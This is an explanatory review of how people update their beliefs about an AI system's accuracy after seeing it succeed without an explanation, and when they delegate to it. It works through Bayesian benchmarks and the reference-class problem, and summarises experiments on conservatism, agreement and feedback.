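# How people update their trust in an AI after it succeeds without explaining itself

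## The situation and the question

A radiologist runs a chest scan through an artificial intelligence (AI) system that looks for tumours. The system flags a tumour without giving reasons, and a biopsy confirms it. A week later, the radiologist receives a similar scan from another patient and must either read it herself or accept the system's answer.

The first scan was an *unexplained success*, meaning that someone saw an AI produce a correct result without an explanation of how it did so. People who use AI for loan decisions, translations or computer code see such successes all the time, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding out where it came from. Probability theory gives a standard for how confident they should then be that the AI will get the next, similar case right. Experiments by psychologists, economists and computer scientists show how confident people actually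 are, and whether they let the AI handle that case.

Handing a task over to an AI can be a mistake even when the AI is good at it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that full automation may not be best when doctors have information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's history.

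### Trust, belief, reliance and delegation

In everyday speech, the radiologist "trusts" the system if she thinks it is accurate, feels comfortable depending on it, or just uses it. Researchers need a separate word for each of these.

A *belief* here is the probability the radiologist assigns to the system reading the next scan correctly. *Trust* is her stated willingness to depend on the system. In the best-known definition, from 2004, John Lee and Katrina See called trust in automation "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they measure it with questionnaires, some with a dozen items and others with a single statement such as "I trust the system". Of the two, only the belief is a number that researchers can compare with the system's record.

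*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output, and it takes two main forms. In the first, the radiologist reads the scan, looks at the system's answer and then may revise her own. Researchers often score this by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If she first puts the chance of a tumour at 40 percent, the system puts it at 80 and she settles on 60, the weight is one half. In the second form, *delegation*, she lets the system decide the case for her before she sees its output. She cannot first check whether the answer looks sensible, so her choice to delegate has to rest on what she expects of the system and of herself.

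These four things tend to change together, but they don't always. The radiologist may believe that the system is right nineteen times in twenty and still read the scan herself, because she will have to answer for its mistakes. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, gives several such motives. Experts hold back when they are responsible for a system they do not control, and some people want to keep control even when that makes their decisions less accurate. People also sometimes hand a morally awkward decision to a machine to avoid blame. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A doctor alone on a night shift might be in that position.

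This distinction matters for reading the evidence. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two earlier experiments on whether explanations increase trust in explainable AI (XAI). In one, the researchers counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and found that explanations raised the count. In the other, the researchers used a questionnaire and found no effect. Both teams called what they measured "trust", so their results seem to conflict, but they may have measured different things. Researchers also can't safely infer one measure from the other. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, lists several studies in which people's reported trust didn't match their behaviour. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance.

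### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The *prior* is the probability a person gives to the AI's success before seeing a result, and the *posterior* is the probability she gives afterwards. To get from the prior to the posterior by Bayes' rule, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about the system by how probable the result was under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

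Suppose the radiologist knows of two kinds of system. Good ones read scans like hers correctly 90 percent of the time and weak ones 60 percent, and she thinks her hospital is equally likely to have bought either kind. Her prior for a correct reading is then 75 percent, the average of the two rates.

If 100 hospitals were in the same position, 50 with a good system and 50 with a weak one, 45 of the good systems and 30 of the weak ones would be right on the first scan. Her system was right, so her hospital is among those 75, of which 45, or 60 percent, have a good system. On the second scan, 90 percent of those 45 and 60 percent of the other 30 would be right again, for a total of 58.5 out of 75. Her system therefore has a 78 percent chance of being right on the second scan.

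So the success should raise her expectation by three points, to 78 percent. That figure is a *Bayesian benchmark*, the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from a stated prior and a stated model of how results come about. Both have to be stated. A colleague might also start at 75 percent, but because he is certain that every such system is right exactly three times in four. His benchmark after one success is still 75 percent, since he already takes the rate as known. Two people can therefore give the same prior, see the same success and rightly reach different estimates, depending on how firmly each held the prior.

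### Coherence and calibration

People can "follow probabilistic expectations" after an AI succeeds in two senses. One is *coherence*, which means that a person's update follows from her own prior. The other is *calibration*, which means that her expectations match the AI's real success rate.

Suppose the hospital's system is right 90 percent of the time. The radiologist's update from 75 to 78 percent is perfectly coherent, but she is still 12 points too low because she has seen too few scans. With many more results, coherent updates would bring her close to 90. Another doctor starts with the same assumptions but is so impressed by the biopsy result that she jumps to 90 percent. Her estimate is perfectly calibrated, but her assumptions don't support the jump. If the hospital had bought a weak system, the same jump would have left her 30 points too high.

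A before-and-after comparison is therefore not enough to test for coherence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people in advance to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct, and then that it was incorrect, and to state what they would expect of the AI in each case. These replies show how firmly a person holds the prior, and the researchers used them to calculate a benchmark for each participant.

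Measuring calibration requires knowing the AI's true record. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, participants guessed that one kind of recommendation was right about 60 percent of the time, but it was right 80 percent of the time. A group can also look well calibrated when few of its members are. For another kind of recommendation, one group's average belief was within three points of the truth because high and low guesses offset each other, but its members were off by about 14 points on average.

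People can also be well or badly calibrated about themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a pair of experiments on explanations and delegation, uses "calibration" to mean the gap between a person's confidence in her own work and her actual results. An estate agent who expects to price three apartments in four correctly but manages two in four is 25 percentage points overconfident. This gap matters as much for delegation as any error about the AI, because the person is choosing between her own work and the AI's.

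### The argument for delegating again

The reasoning that would take the radiologist from the first scan to handing over the second runs as follows.

1. The AI was right about the first case.
2. The second case is similar to the first.
3. Success on one case is evidence of success on similar cases.
4. So the person should now give the AI a higher probability of success on the second case than before.
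5. The person should delegate a case when that probability passes a certain threshold.
6. The new probability passes the threshold.
7. So the person should delegate the second case.

The biopsy settles premise 1 only for the system's answer, not for how the system reached it. The system may have detected the tumour, or a mark that one scanner leaves on images of the sickest patients. This also affects premises 2 and 3, because two scans that look alike to a radiologist can differ in the feature the system depends on. The first success is then poor evidence about the second scan. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term *human projection* for the related habit of assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for the AI. In the worked example, the premises held by assumption, because the same rates of 90 and 60 percent applied to both scans.

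Step 4 gives the direction of the change but not its size, so premise 6 needs separate support. If only accuracy matters, the threshold in premise 5 is the radiologist's own success rate on such scans. A radiologist who is right 85 percent of the time should keep reading them herself, since 78 percent is still below her threshold. One who is right 70 percent of the time should have delegated the first scan, when the figure was 75 percent. The success changes the right decision only for someone whose threshold lies between 75 and 78 percent. Costs, time and responsibility move the threshold up or down, but they do not widen that range.

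An explanation could help at the weak points. If the radiologist learned that the system had responded to the tissue and not to the scanner's mark, she would have a better idea of which other scans it is likely to get right. If she learned that it had responded to the mark, she should expect less of it than she would after an unexplained success.

### The experiment that would answer the question

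In a direct test, participants would first estimate how likely the AI is to get a certain kind of case right, with a reward for accuracy. They would all then see the AI get one such case right, and a randomly chosen group would also see an explanation of the answer. Next, participants would be given a similar case and, before seeing the AI's output, would choose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They would earn money if the answer was correct.

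The design has five elements. The prior is needed to tell whether a participant's update was coherent. Showing a single success separates its effect from that of a track record. Random assignment ensures that the people who get explanations are not simply those who wanted them. The similar case applies premises 2 and 3, and the money gives people a reason to choose what they judge best. It would also help to ask for the posterior and a trust rating before the choice, and to include a comparison group that sees no result.

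No published study seems to combine all five, so the evidence has to come in pieces.

The closest evidence on belief is an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. They paid people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved a mathematics problem, showed them one success or failure of ChatGPT's on a different problem, and asked for the prediction again. The experiment did not compare explained with unexplained answers, and some of the successes may have included a little working, since participants saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's output. Participants did not delegate anything in this experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux studied delegation separately, with people who made sixty paid choices and learned the result of each.

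Biswas and colleagues recorded belief, trust and delegation in the same study. Their 240 participants did ten trials of each of three kinds of task with a simulated AI, received no explanations, and could earn a bonus for good performance. On the second trial of a task, a participant is in roughly the radiologist's position, having seen one result and now facing a similar case. But that result may have been a failure, the participant may already have seen the same AI do another task, and the main analyses pool all the trials.

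*Knowing (Not) to Know* randomly varied explanations among estate agents and finance professionals, who chose whether to delegate predictions to an AI before seeing its output. The estate agents could win prizes for accurate predictions. Both groups learned how the AI had done only at the end, so they delegated without having seen it succeed. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) independently randomized who got explanations and who learned the outcomes. Their 1,511 participants predicted whether couples would want a second date. However, the study measured the weight of advice over ten predictions, after participants had seen the AI's answer.

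Two more experiments come close in other ways. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), players of a lemonade-stand game got advice with different kinds of explanation and could accept or ignore it each time. The advice was perfect for several game days, however, so they were responding to a run of successes. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures, without explanations, and asked whether they would "count on" the next outcome being a success. That choice is more like betting on the AI than handing it a case, and it also follows a track record.

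## What one success should change

The worked example, in which one success raised the radiologist's estimate from 75 to 78 percent, allowed for only two kinds of system. A more flexible model allows any success rate from 0 to 100 percent and describes a person's prior with two numbers, the success rate she expects and how firmly she holds that expectation.

### How far to move

Suppose the radiologist expects the system to be right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had watched it read ten scans and get eight right. One more success would make nine out of eleven, so her expectation should rise to about 82 percent. Her *prior strength* is ten, meaning that her opinion counts as much as ten observed scans, even if it came from a brochure, a colleague or her experience with other software.

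In general, let m be the prior expectation and n the prior strength. The prior then counts as mn successes in n cases. A success adds one to both counts, so the new expectation is

(mn + 1) / (n + 1) = m + (1 − m) / (n + 1)

A success raises the expectation by the remaining distance to certainty, 1 − m, divided by n + 1. A failure lowers it by m/(n + 1), which is a larger change when m is above one half.

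Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model. The Beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible the person finds each possible success rate. "Binomial" refers to the assumption that the system has the same unknown probability of getting each case right. Three priors show how much a prior's strength matters.

| Prior expectation | Prior strength | After one success | After one failure |
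|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 10 | 82% | 73% |
| 80% | 1 | 90% | 40% |

The 50 percent prior describes someone who finds every success rate equally plausible. The last prior describes someone who suspects the system is either excellent or nearly useless, so a single result changes her estimate a lot. The radiologist in the worked example updated as if her prior had the weight of a little over seven scans. Her colleague was certain of the rate, which made the prior strength effectively infinite.

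Almost any rise in trust after one success is consistent with some prior. If a person goes from 80 to 95 percent, the formula implies a prior strength of one third, which is odd but coherent. If her trust doesn't change, she may already have been sure of the AI's success rate. Only a fall would be incoherent, as long as the next case is of exactly the same kind.

A test of rationality therefore has to measure prior strength as well, which is why Biswas and colleagues asked hypothetical questions. Under the model, the gap between a person's expectation after a success and her expectation after a failure is always 1/(n + 1), where n is her prior strength. If she says 80 percent now, 82 after a success and 72 after a failure, the gap is 10 points, or one tenth, so her prior strength is nine. The researchers could then compute how far she should move after each real result. The steps get smaller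 as results come in, because after t results the divisor is n + t.

The three answers can also contradict each other. A prior has to equal the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is. A person who says 80 now, 90 after a success and 80 after a failure breaks this rule, because the weighted average of her posteriors is 88, not 80. Biswas and colleagues checked for unusable answers, such as those that put the AI's chances higher after a failure than after a success, and repeated their analysis under stricter and looser rules for handling them.

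Their method takes a person's imagined reaction as evidence of her prior, but imagined reactions can be biased too. Someone who underreacts both when she imagines a success and when she sees one will look coherent. An experimenter could avoid this by giving participants the prior, for instance by telling them that half the available systems are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent. But the experiment would then show how well people reason with stated probabilities, which differs from how they judge a real product.

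### When the next case is only similar

So far the second scan has been one more case from the same pile. In practice it comes from another patient, and perhaps from another scanner. Let A stand for the system reading the first scan correctly and B for reading the second correctly. The basic fact about conditional probability, as Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, states it, is that the probability of one thing given another equals the probability of both divided by the probability of the thing given. So

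P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Subtracting P(B) from both sides gives the change that the first success should bring about:

P(B|A) − P(B) = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / P(A) = Cov(A,B) / P(A)

The *covariance*, Cov(A,B), is the amount by which the probability of two successes exceeds what it would be if the two results were unrelated.

Suppose the radiologist thinks the system has a 70 percent chance of being right on each scan, and that its results on two scans have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always match. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.084. Dividing this by 0.7, the chance that the first scan is right, gives 0.12, so a success on the first scan should raise her estimate for the second by 12 points, to 82 percent. Out of 1,000 pairs of scans, she expects the system to get the first scan right in 700 and both right in 574. If the results were unrelated,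 she would expect both to be right in only 490.

When the two success rates are equal, the rise is the correlation times 1 − m. Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that the correlation is 1/(n + 1), so for two cases of the same kind, a weak prior and a high correlation are the same thing. The radiologist treats the results of the two scans as correlated because she is unsure about something that affects both, such as whether her hospital bought a good system, even though the first scan has no influence on the second.

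"Similar" has to mean that an AI that succeeds on one case tends to succeed on the other. This may not be true of cases that look alike. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus but none in single-variable calculus. A user who had seen it do multivariable calculus would naturally give it single-variable problems, which are easier, and it would get them all wrong.

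A success can be a reason to trust a system less on a case that looks similar, though not on one of the same kind. Suppose the radiologist thinks her system is equally likely to be a good one, which is right on 90 percent of all scans, or a crude one, which flags a tumour on every scan. She therefore gives it a 45 percent chance of being right about a healthy patient. The system then correctly flags a tumour. The crude system was certain to do that and the good one only 90 percent likely to, so the crude one is now slightly more probable, and her estimate for a healthy patient should drop to about 43 percent.

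Experiments can test what people take to be correlated. Vafa and colleagues designed a survey around the quantity in the formula. Participants judged how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its response to another question, and then judged the first again. In a pilot with randomly paired questions from standard AI tests, most pairs produced no change. Their framework allows for people who hold joint beliefs about both questions and update them by Bayes' rule, and such people should not change their judgment if they see no connection between the questions. But participants may also have kept their answers because they couldn't be bothered to reconsider, and the survey's flat fee gave them no financial reason to. A later section covers which connections people do see and a model that explains them by the AI's ability and the difficulty of the cases.

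### Successes that somebody selected

Both formulas assume that the radiologist would have heard about the first result whether it was good or bad, but often she wouldn't have. If the success was a demonstration by the company that sells the system, the company probably chose which result to show.

Suppose again that the system is equally likely to be a good one, right 90 percent of the time, or a weak one, right 60 percent of the time. The salesman ran it on three scans beforehand and shows her one that it got right. The chance of getting at least one of three scans right is 99.9 percent for a good system and 93.6 percent for a weak one. Since she would almost certainly have seen a success either way, the accuracy she expects should rise only from 75 percent to about 75.5, whereas an unselected success would have raised it to 78. If the salesman would have kept trying until he had a success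 to show, she has learned nothing and should stay at 75.

A success can still be informative even if a failure would have been hidden. If the salesman ran a single scan and would have said nothing had it gone wrong, the success counts in full, because a weak system would have left him with nothing to show 40 percent of the time. She needs to know how likely she was to see a success from a bad system. That depends on how many attempts came before it, which few viewers of a demonstration know.

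People's decisions also unintentionally limit which of an AI's results they see. If the hospital orders biopsies only for patients whose scans the system has flagged, the radiologist finds out how often a flag is right but never how many tumours the system missed. A system that flags only the most obvious tumours would build up a perfect record this way. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done. People who distrust an AI see even less of its record. According to the study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, this explains some of the apparent aversion to algorithms: people who ignore a recommendation often never learn whether it was correct, so they have no reason to change their minds.

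### When nobody knows whether the AI was right

The radiologist learned from the biopsy that the system was right. Many users get no such confirmation, and the closest they can get is checking whether the AI's answer matches their own.

Agreement between the radiologist and the system can be evidence that the system is right. Suppose each gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 scans, both will be right on 49 and both wrong on 9. They agree on all 58 of these because there are only two possible answers, so when they agree, they are right 84 percent of the time (49 out of 58). On the other 42 scans they disagree, and the system is right on half of them.

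An unconfirmed agreement should change the radiologist's expectation for the next scan less than a confirmed success does. With the same two kinds of system, if she is right 70 percent of the time, agreement should raise her expectation from 75 to 76.5 percent, half as much as the biopsy did. If she were right only half the time, she would learn nothing from agreement. She learns more from it when she is especially sure about a scan, because her own judgment is then nearly as good as a check of the system's answer.

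Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often a judge and an independent advisor agree. If the judge's accuracy is a and the advisor's is b, they agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of cases, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 54 percent. The two advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but by only 8 points in agreement. A judge who treated the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy would also underrate both advisors.

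The two researchers tested whether people learn in this way. Their 46 participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, heard the opinion of one of four computer-controlled advisors with human faces and voices, and could then revise their answer. Half the participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. The other half got no feedback, but the accurate advisors still influenced them more than the inaccurate ones did. This group also tended to rate the accurate advisors as more competent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

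Independence is the condition that tends to fail. If the radiologist and the system both mistake the same kind of scar for a tumour, they will agree on scars and be wrong together. In the extreme case, the system makes exactly her errors, so it always agrees with her and its agreement is no evidence that she is right. Pescetelli and Yeung created a milder version in a second experiment, also with 46 people, by setting each advisor's accuracy and agreement rate separately, at 80 or 60 percent. Without feedback, participants rated the advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how much participants followed the advice. Participants who got feedback gave weight mainly to accuracy, but they also favoured the advisors who agreed with them more often. That preference is hard to explain as inference,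 because the feedback had already shown them how accurate each advisor was. *Psychology of advisor choice*, which partly replicates these findings, raises the possibility that people simply like agreement when they lose nothing by it.

Lu and Yin found the same tendency with AI. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their partner again, with help from a machine-learning model's predictions. In the first 20 tasks, chosen because people feel confident about them, the model agreed with the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of tasks, depending on the group. Nobody received feedback. In ten further tasks, where people tend to be unsure and the model made identical predictions for everyone, those who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation.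 They also thought the model was more accurate, although it had been right on 70 percent of the first 20 tasks in every group. Inferring accuracy from agreement would have been sound if the model's errors were independent of people's, but the researchers had arranged the errors so that the inference failed.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right on 50 or 80 percent of them. How much participants relied on the model then depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear influence.

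Other evidence suggests that agreement matters less. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, alongside an algorithm set to match their answers on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. The number of matches barely changed how much they relied on the algorithm afterwards. Among participants who got no feedback, reliance was slightly higher after five matches than after one, but rose no further at nine. More agreement did make these participants more confident in their own predictions.

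The conflict with Lu and Yin's result is smaller than it looks, because the two teams varied agreement on different kinds of questions. Lu and Yin used questions that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues chose questions that people found hard, and their participants got only 45 percent right. By the formula, agreement with someone who does no better than a coin toss carries no useful information, so participants who knew how inaccurate they were should not have reacted to it. Fogliato and colleagues had also told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which left participants less to infer.

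Confidence doesn't explain everything, though. In a third experiment by Lu and Yin, people who disagreed with the model on questions they felt sure about relied on it less only if they had also felt sure about the questions where they agreed with it. By Bayes' rule, the confident disagreement should have counted against the model either way. Those who felt sure only where they disagreed had also come to doubt their own accuracy, and someone who thinks less of both herself and the model has no clear reason to rely on it less.

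In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer science and logic questions, discuss four of them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and then discuss a fifth, on which the chatbot always argued against their answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers made sure that the chatbot agreed with each student on two of the four questions and that the student's confident answers to all four were right only half the time, so students could not judge its accuracy from its agreement or their own confidence.

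Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference to how often it persuaded students. On the fifth question, it persuaded them 90 percent of the time if it had been right throughout and 89 percent if it had been wrong throughout. In a separate experiment where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95 and 61 percent. The students without feedback did report that the accurate chatbot had made fewer errors, so some had noticed a difference, but it didn't show in their behavior.

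One part of a follow-up by Jones and colleagues comes closer to unexplained success, because the AI gave answers without reasons. Its fifth answer was always wrong and contradicted something the student knew and was very sure of. Among students who got feedback, 25 percent adopted that answer after four correct ones, compared with 6 percent after four wrong ones. Among students without feedback, who saw the same answers but had no way of knowing whether they were correct, the figures were 19 and 16 percent, too close to tell apart. The experiment measured whether students followed advice after a run of four answers, so it doesn't show how much a single success affects trust.

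### The reference-class objection

All these calculations estimate the chance that the system reads one particular scan correctly. Some philosophers of probability have long objected that no such number exists, or at least that we can't get it from evidence. To estimate it, we have to count how often the system succeeds on a group of similar scans, known as a *reference class*. But the scan belongs to many groups. It is a chest scan, a scan from the hospital's older machine and a scan of a smoker, and the system may have a different success rate on each.

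Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a puzzle that shows why one can't just pick the best group to estimate from. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 99 percent did not pay. Among the boy scouts in the crowd, only 10 percent did not pay, and among the Canadians, a third did not. How likely is it that Alfred, a Canadian former boy scout, got in without paying? The usual advice, to use the narrowest group with reliable data, doesn't answer this, because neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only person in both.

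A single success makes the difficulty worse. The system's record is now one out of one for chest scans, for scans from the older machine and for smokers. The data give no reason to prefer any of these groups, and nobody would conclude from them that the system is always right.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek splits the problem in two. The metaphysical part asks for *the* probability that the system gets this scan right. Hájek answers that there is no such thing, because a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. The scan has one probability of being read correctly given that it is a chest scan and another given that it came from the older machine, and the two don't conflict. The covariance formula fits this view, since it gives only the probability of B given A. The epistemological part is which of these probabilities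 a person should use when she has to decide, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

Another reply treats the probability as a *credence*, a person's degree of confidence in the individual case. The radiologist then needn't choose a single group. She can spread her confidence over several hypotheses about what the system responds to and take the average. Suppose she thinks the system is equally likely to respond to the tissue or to a mark left by the older machine. If its chance of being right on the second scan is 90 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, her credence is 70 percent.

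But the first success may not help her to improve on it. If the first scan had both the tumour and the mark, the success was equally likely under both hypotheses, and she should stay at 70. That number depends entirely on the weights she began with, and somebody who began with other weights would be just as coherent. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller has defended the credence reading for medicine, arguing that it avoids several problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, answers that Fuller has misidentified the real issue and so has not solved it. The example supports Devanesan at least in that calling the number a credence doesn't tell the radiologist what it should be.

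More data would help. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no purely statistical solution for an individual case, but they prove that it shrinks when people make and check many predictions. Suppose one doctor predicts the system's success from the type of scanner and another from the patient's age, and there are many scans on which they disagree by more than five points. If we group those scans by which doctor gave the higher figure, at least one group will be large. The system's actual success rate in that group can't match both doctors' average predictions, so at least one doctor is measurably wrong there and can correct the error. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, and since errors can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. By then the two doctors agree closely on nearly all scans.

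Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes roughly 34,000 checked outcomes to bring two reasonably good sets of predictions within five points of each other on 95 percent of cases. A hospital network could collect that many, but until someone does, a radiologist with one biopsy result has a benchmark that depends on what she already believes about which scans belong in the same group.

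## How far people's expectations move

Even without an agreed reference class, researchers can ask a person for her own prior, show her a result, and check whether she changes her expectation as much as that prior implies. Biswas and colleagues did this with 240 American adults across 7,200 trials.

### Half the expected step

In three tasks, participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day of travel, and answered everyday questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on three of the ten sentences, six of the ten travel plans and nine of the ten pictures. They varied the order of the tasks and placed the errors at random. After every trial, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next trial right. The main result concerns these estimates, not the trust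 ratings.

The hypothetical answers that participants gave before each task fixed their prior strength, and with it their benchmark for all ten trials. Someone who says 70 percent now, 76 after a correct answer and 56 after an incorrect one has a prior strength of four, because the gap of 20 points is one fifth, or 1/(n + 1). After result number t, her benchmark changes by

(result − previous benchmark) / (n + t)

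where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. If the AI gets the first trial right and the second wrong, her benchmark rises by 6 points to 76 percent and then falls by almost 13, to 63.

Biswas and colleagues compared how far people's expectations actually moved with these steps and estimated one slope for the whole group. A slope of 1 would mean people took the full step, and a slope of 0 would mean they ignored the results. The slope was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06. At that rate, someone's expectation would rise by about 3 points after the first trial in the example and fall by 6 or 7 after the second. Psychologists call this *conservatism*, which means updating in the right direction but by less than the Bayesian benchmark.

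That figure comes from 3,430 updates, fewer than half the total, because the strictest rule dropped every set of ten trials for which the participant's hypothetical answers failed a quality check. With a more lenient rule, the researchers kept 5,670 updates and got a slope of 0.47. When they instead assigned people with unusable answers an assumed prior strength of 5, 10 or 20, they had 6,560 updates and got slopes between 0.47 and 0.49. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the small updates, because participants who gave the most sensible hypothetical answers also moved about half as far as they should have.

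The slope of 0.5 means that people's real reactions were half as large as the ones they had imagined, but the error may be in what they imagined. Asking someone to imagine a failure and then say what she would think can encourage her to change her estimate. If people imagined reacting twice as strongly as their priors warranted, then reacted to real results exactly as they should, the slope would also be 0.5. The experiment has no second measure of prior strength that could rule this out.

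Random error in the hypothetical answers also lowers the slope, even if people get them right on average. Suppose everyone expects the AI to be right 80 percent of the time, with a prior strength of nine, and reacts perfectly, rising 2 points after a success and falling 8 after a failure. Half of them understate their imagined reactions, which makes their benchmark steps half the proper size, and the rest overstate them, which makes theirs one and a half times the proper size. The best-fitting slope is then 0.8 instead of 1, because people with larger benchmark steps have more influence on the line.

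Noise alone could bring the slope down to 0.52 only if the typical error were nearly as large as the step itself. That would be a large error, but the questions are unusual and people may well answer them badly. The slope did drop slightly when the researchers included more doubtful answers, as it would if noise were part of the explanation.

The difficulty of particular questions is a less promising explanation for the gap between real and imagined reactions. When a participant answered the hypothetical question, she didn't know which sentence was coming, so a coherent answer would already have averaged over easy and hard ones. Her real reaction may reasonably be smaller than the imagined one after the AI gets an easy sentence right, but it should be larger after other successes, and the two should match on average.

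A bigger problem for the radiologist's case is that the slope pools successes and failures. For the person at 80 percent, the benchmark rises by 2 points after a success and falls by 8 after a failure. Because the researchers first subtracted each participant's average change within a task, the slope depends only, ignoring that steps shrink over time, on the difference between her reactions to success and failure. Her slope would be one half if she rose by 1 point after each success and fell by 4 after each failure, or if she never rose and fell by 5. It would also be one half if she rose by 5 and never fell, even though she would then be greatly overreacting to success.

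Biswas and colleagues report that the pattern held across tasks and for most individuals, but they don't give separate results for successes or for the first success alone. Their data could provide an estimate for the first success, since the AI should have got the first trial right in about 430 of the 720 sets of trials. Only about 144 of those would come from a participant's first task, before experience with the same AI on other tasks could affect her answers.

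### Reports that stay the same

An average of half a step could mean that everyone moves half a step, or that some people move a full step while others don't move at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to find out which. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67 percent of the results and changed it by five points or more after only 24 percent.

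When Biswas and colleagues left out the unchanged reports, the slope rose from 0.49 to 0.95. Leaving out the cases in which people didn't react is bound to make the reactions look stronger, so the higher slope doesn't show that people update properly whenever they update at all. The researchers present it only as a description of where the average comes from.

Ignoring most results also makes a person's estimates less accurate, however well they handle the rest. Some participants never changed an estimate in all 30 trials, so they started and finished each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy. The others started 30.5 points away and finished 21.1 points away. The results were no less surprising for the people who never changed their estimates, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

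The original paper offered several explanations for conservatism, and the unchanged estimates fit some better than others. One is that people have limited attention and take in only part of the evidence, which would leave many estimates unchanged and move a few by the full amount. Another is anchoring, in which people start from their old estimate and adjust it too little. Anchoring alone should produce many small changes, but these were uncommon.

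People's beliefs can change without their reports changing, though. A person who expects the AI to succeed 80 percent of the time, with a prior strength of ten, should move to 82 after a success and to 73 after a failure. If she answers only in multiples of five, she will stay at 80 after the success but report 75 after the failure. Rounding therefore hides reactions to success in particular, at least among people who already think well of the AI. Biswas and colleagues also mention fatigue and the lack of a reason to report small changes.

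Rounding is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. If people updated fully but rounded their answers, the changes hidden by rounding would add up over several successes until a person's answer jumped by more than the latest result warranted. The slope among the reports that did change should then be well above 1, but it was slightly below 1.

People changed their estimates more often when a result was further from what they had expected. Among equally surprising results, the odds of a change were about 12 percent lower after a correct answer than after an incorrect one. On the first trial of a task, 37 percent of estimates changed, counting successes and failures together. People who already expected the AI to be right would find a success less surprising than a failure, so most of them probably kept the same estimate after a first success.

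Predicting whose expectations will stay the same is harder. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation reliably distinguished the sets of trials with flat estimates from the others, and many participants gave flat estimates in one task but not in the next.

### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

Herold and colleagues instead kept the record the same and changed its source. They analysed 810 of their 900 participants, after dropping the fastest five percent and the slowest five percent. Each participant saw 24 records of eight results. One group believed the results came from an AI model predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, and another believed they came from a person making the same predictions. A third group saw them as dice rolls, where a roll succeeded if it beat a hidden threshold. Participants said whether they would count on the ninth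 result being a success, and were paid if one randomly chosen decision was right.

Every record had a counterpart with the numbers of successes and failures swapped, so six successes and two failures was paired with two successes and six failures. The researchers measured how much more often a participant counted on success after the better record in each pair than after the worse one. A score of 1 means the participant always counted on success after the better record and never after the worse one, and a score of 0 means the record made no difference on average. The average score was 0.56 for the AI, 0.61 for the person and 0.30 for the dice.

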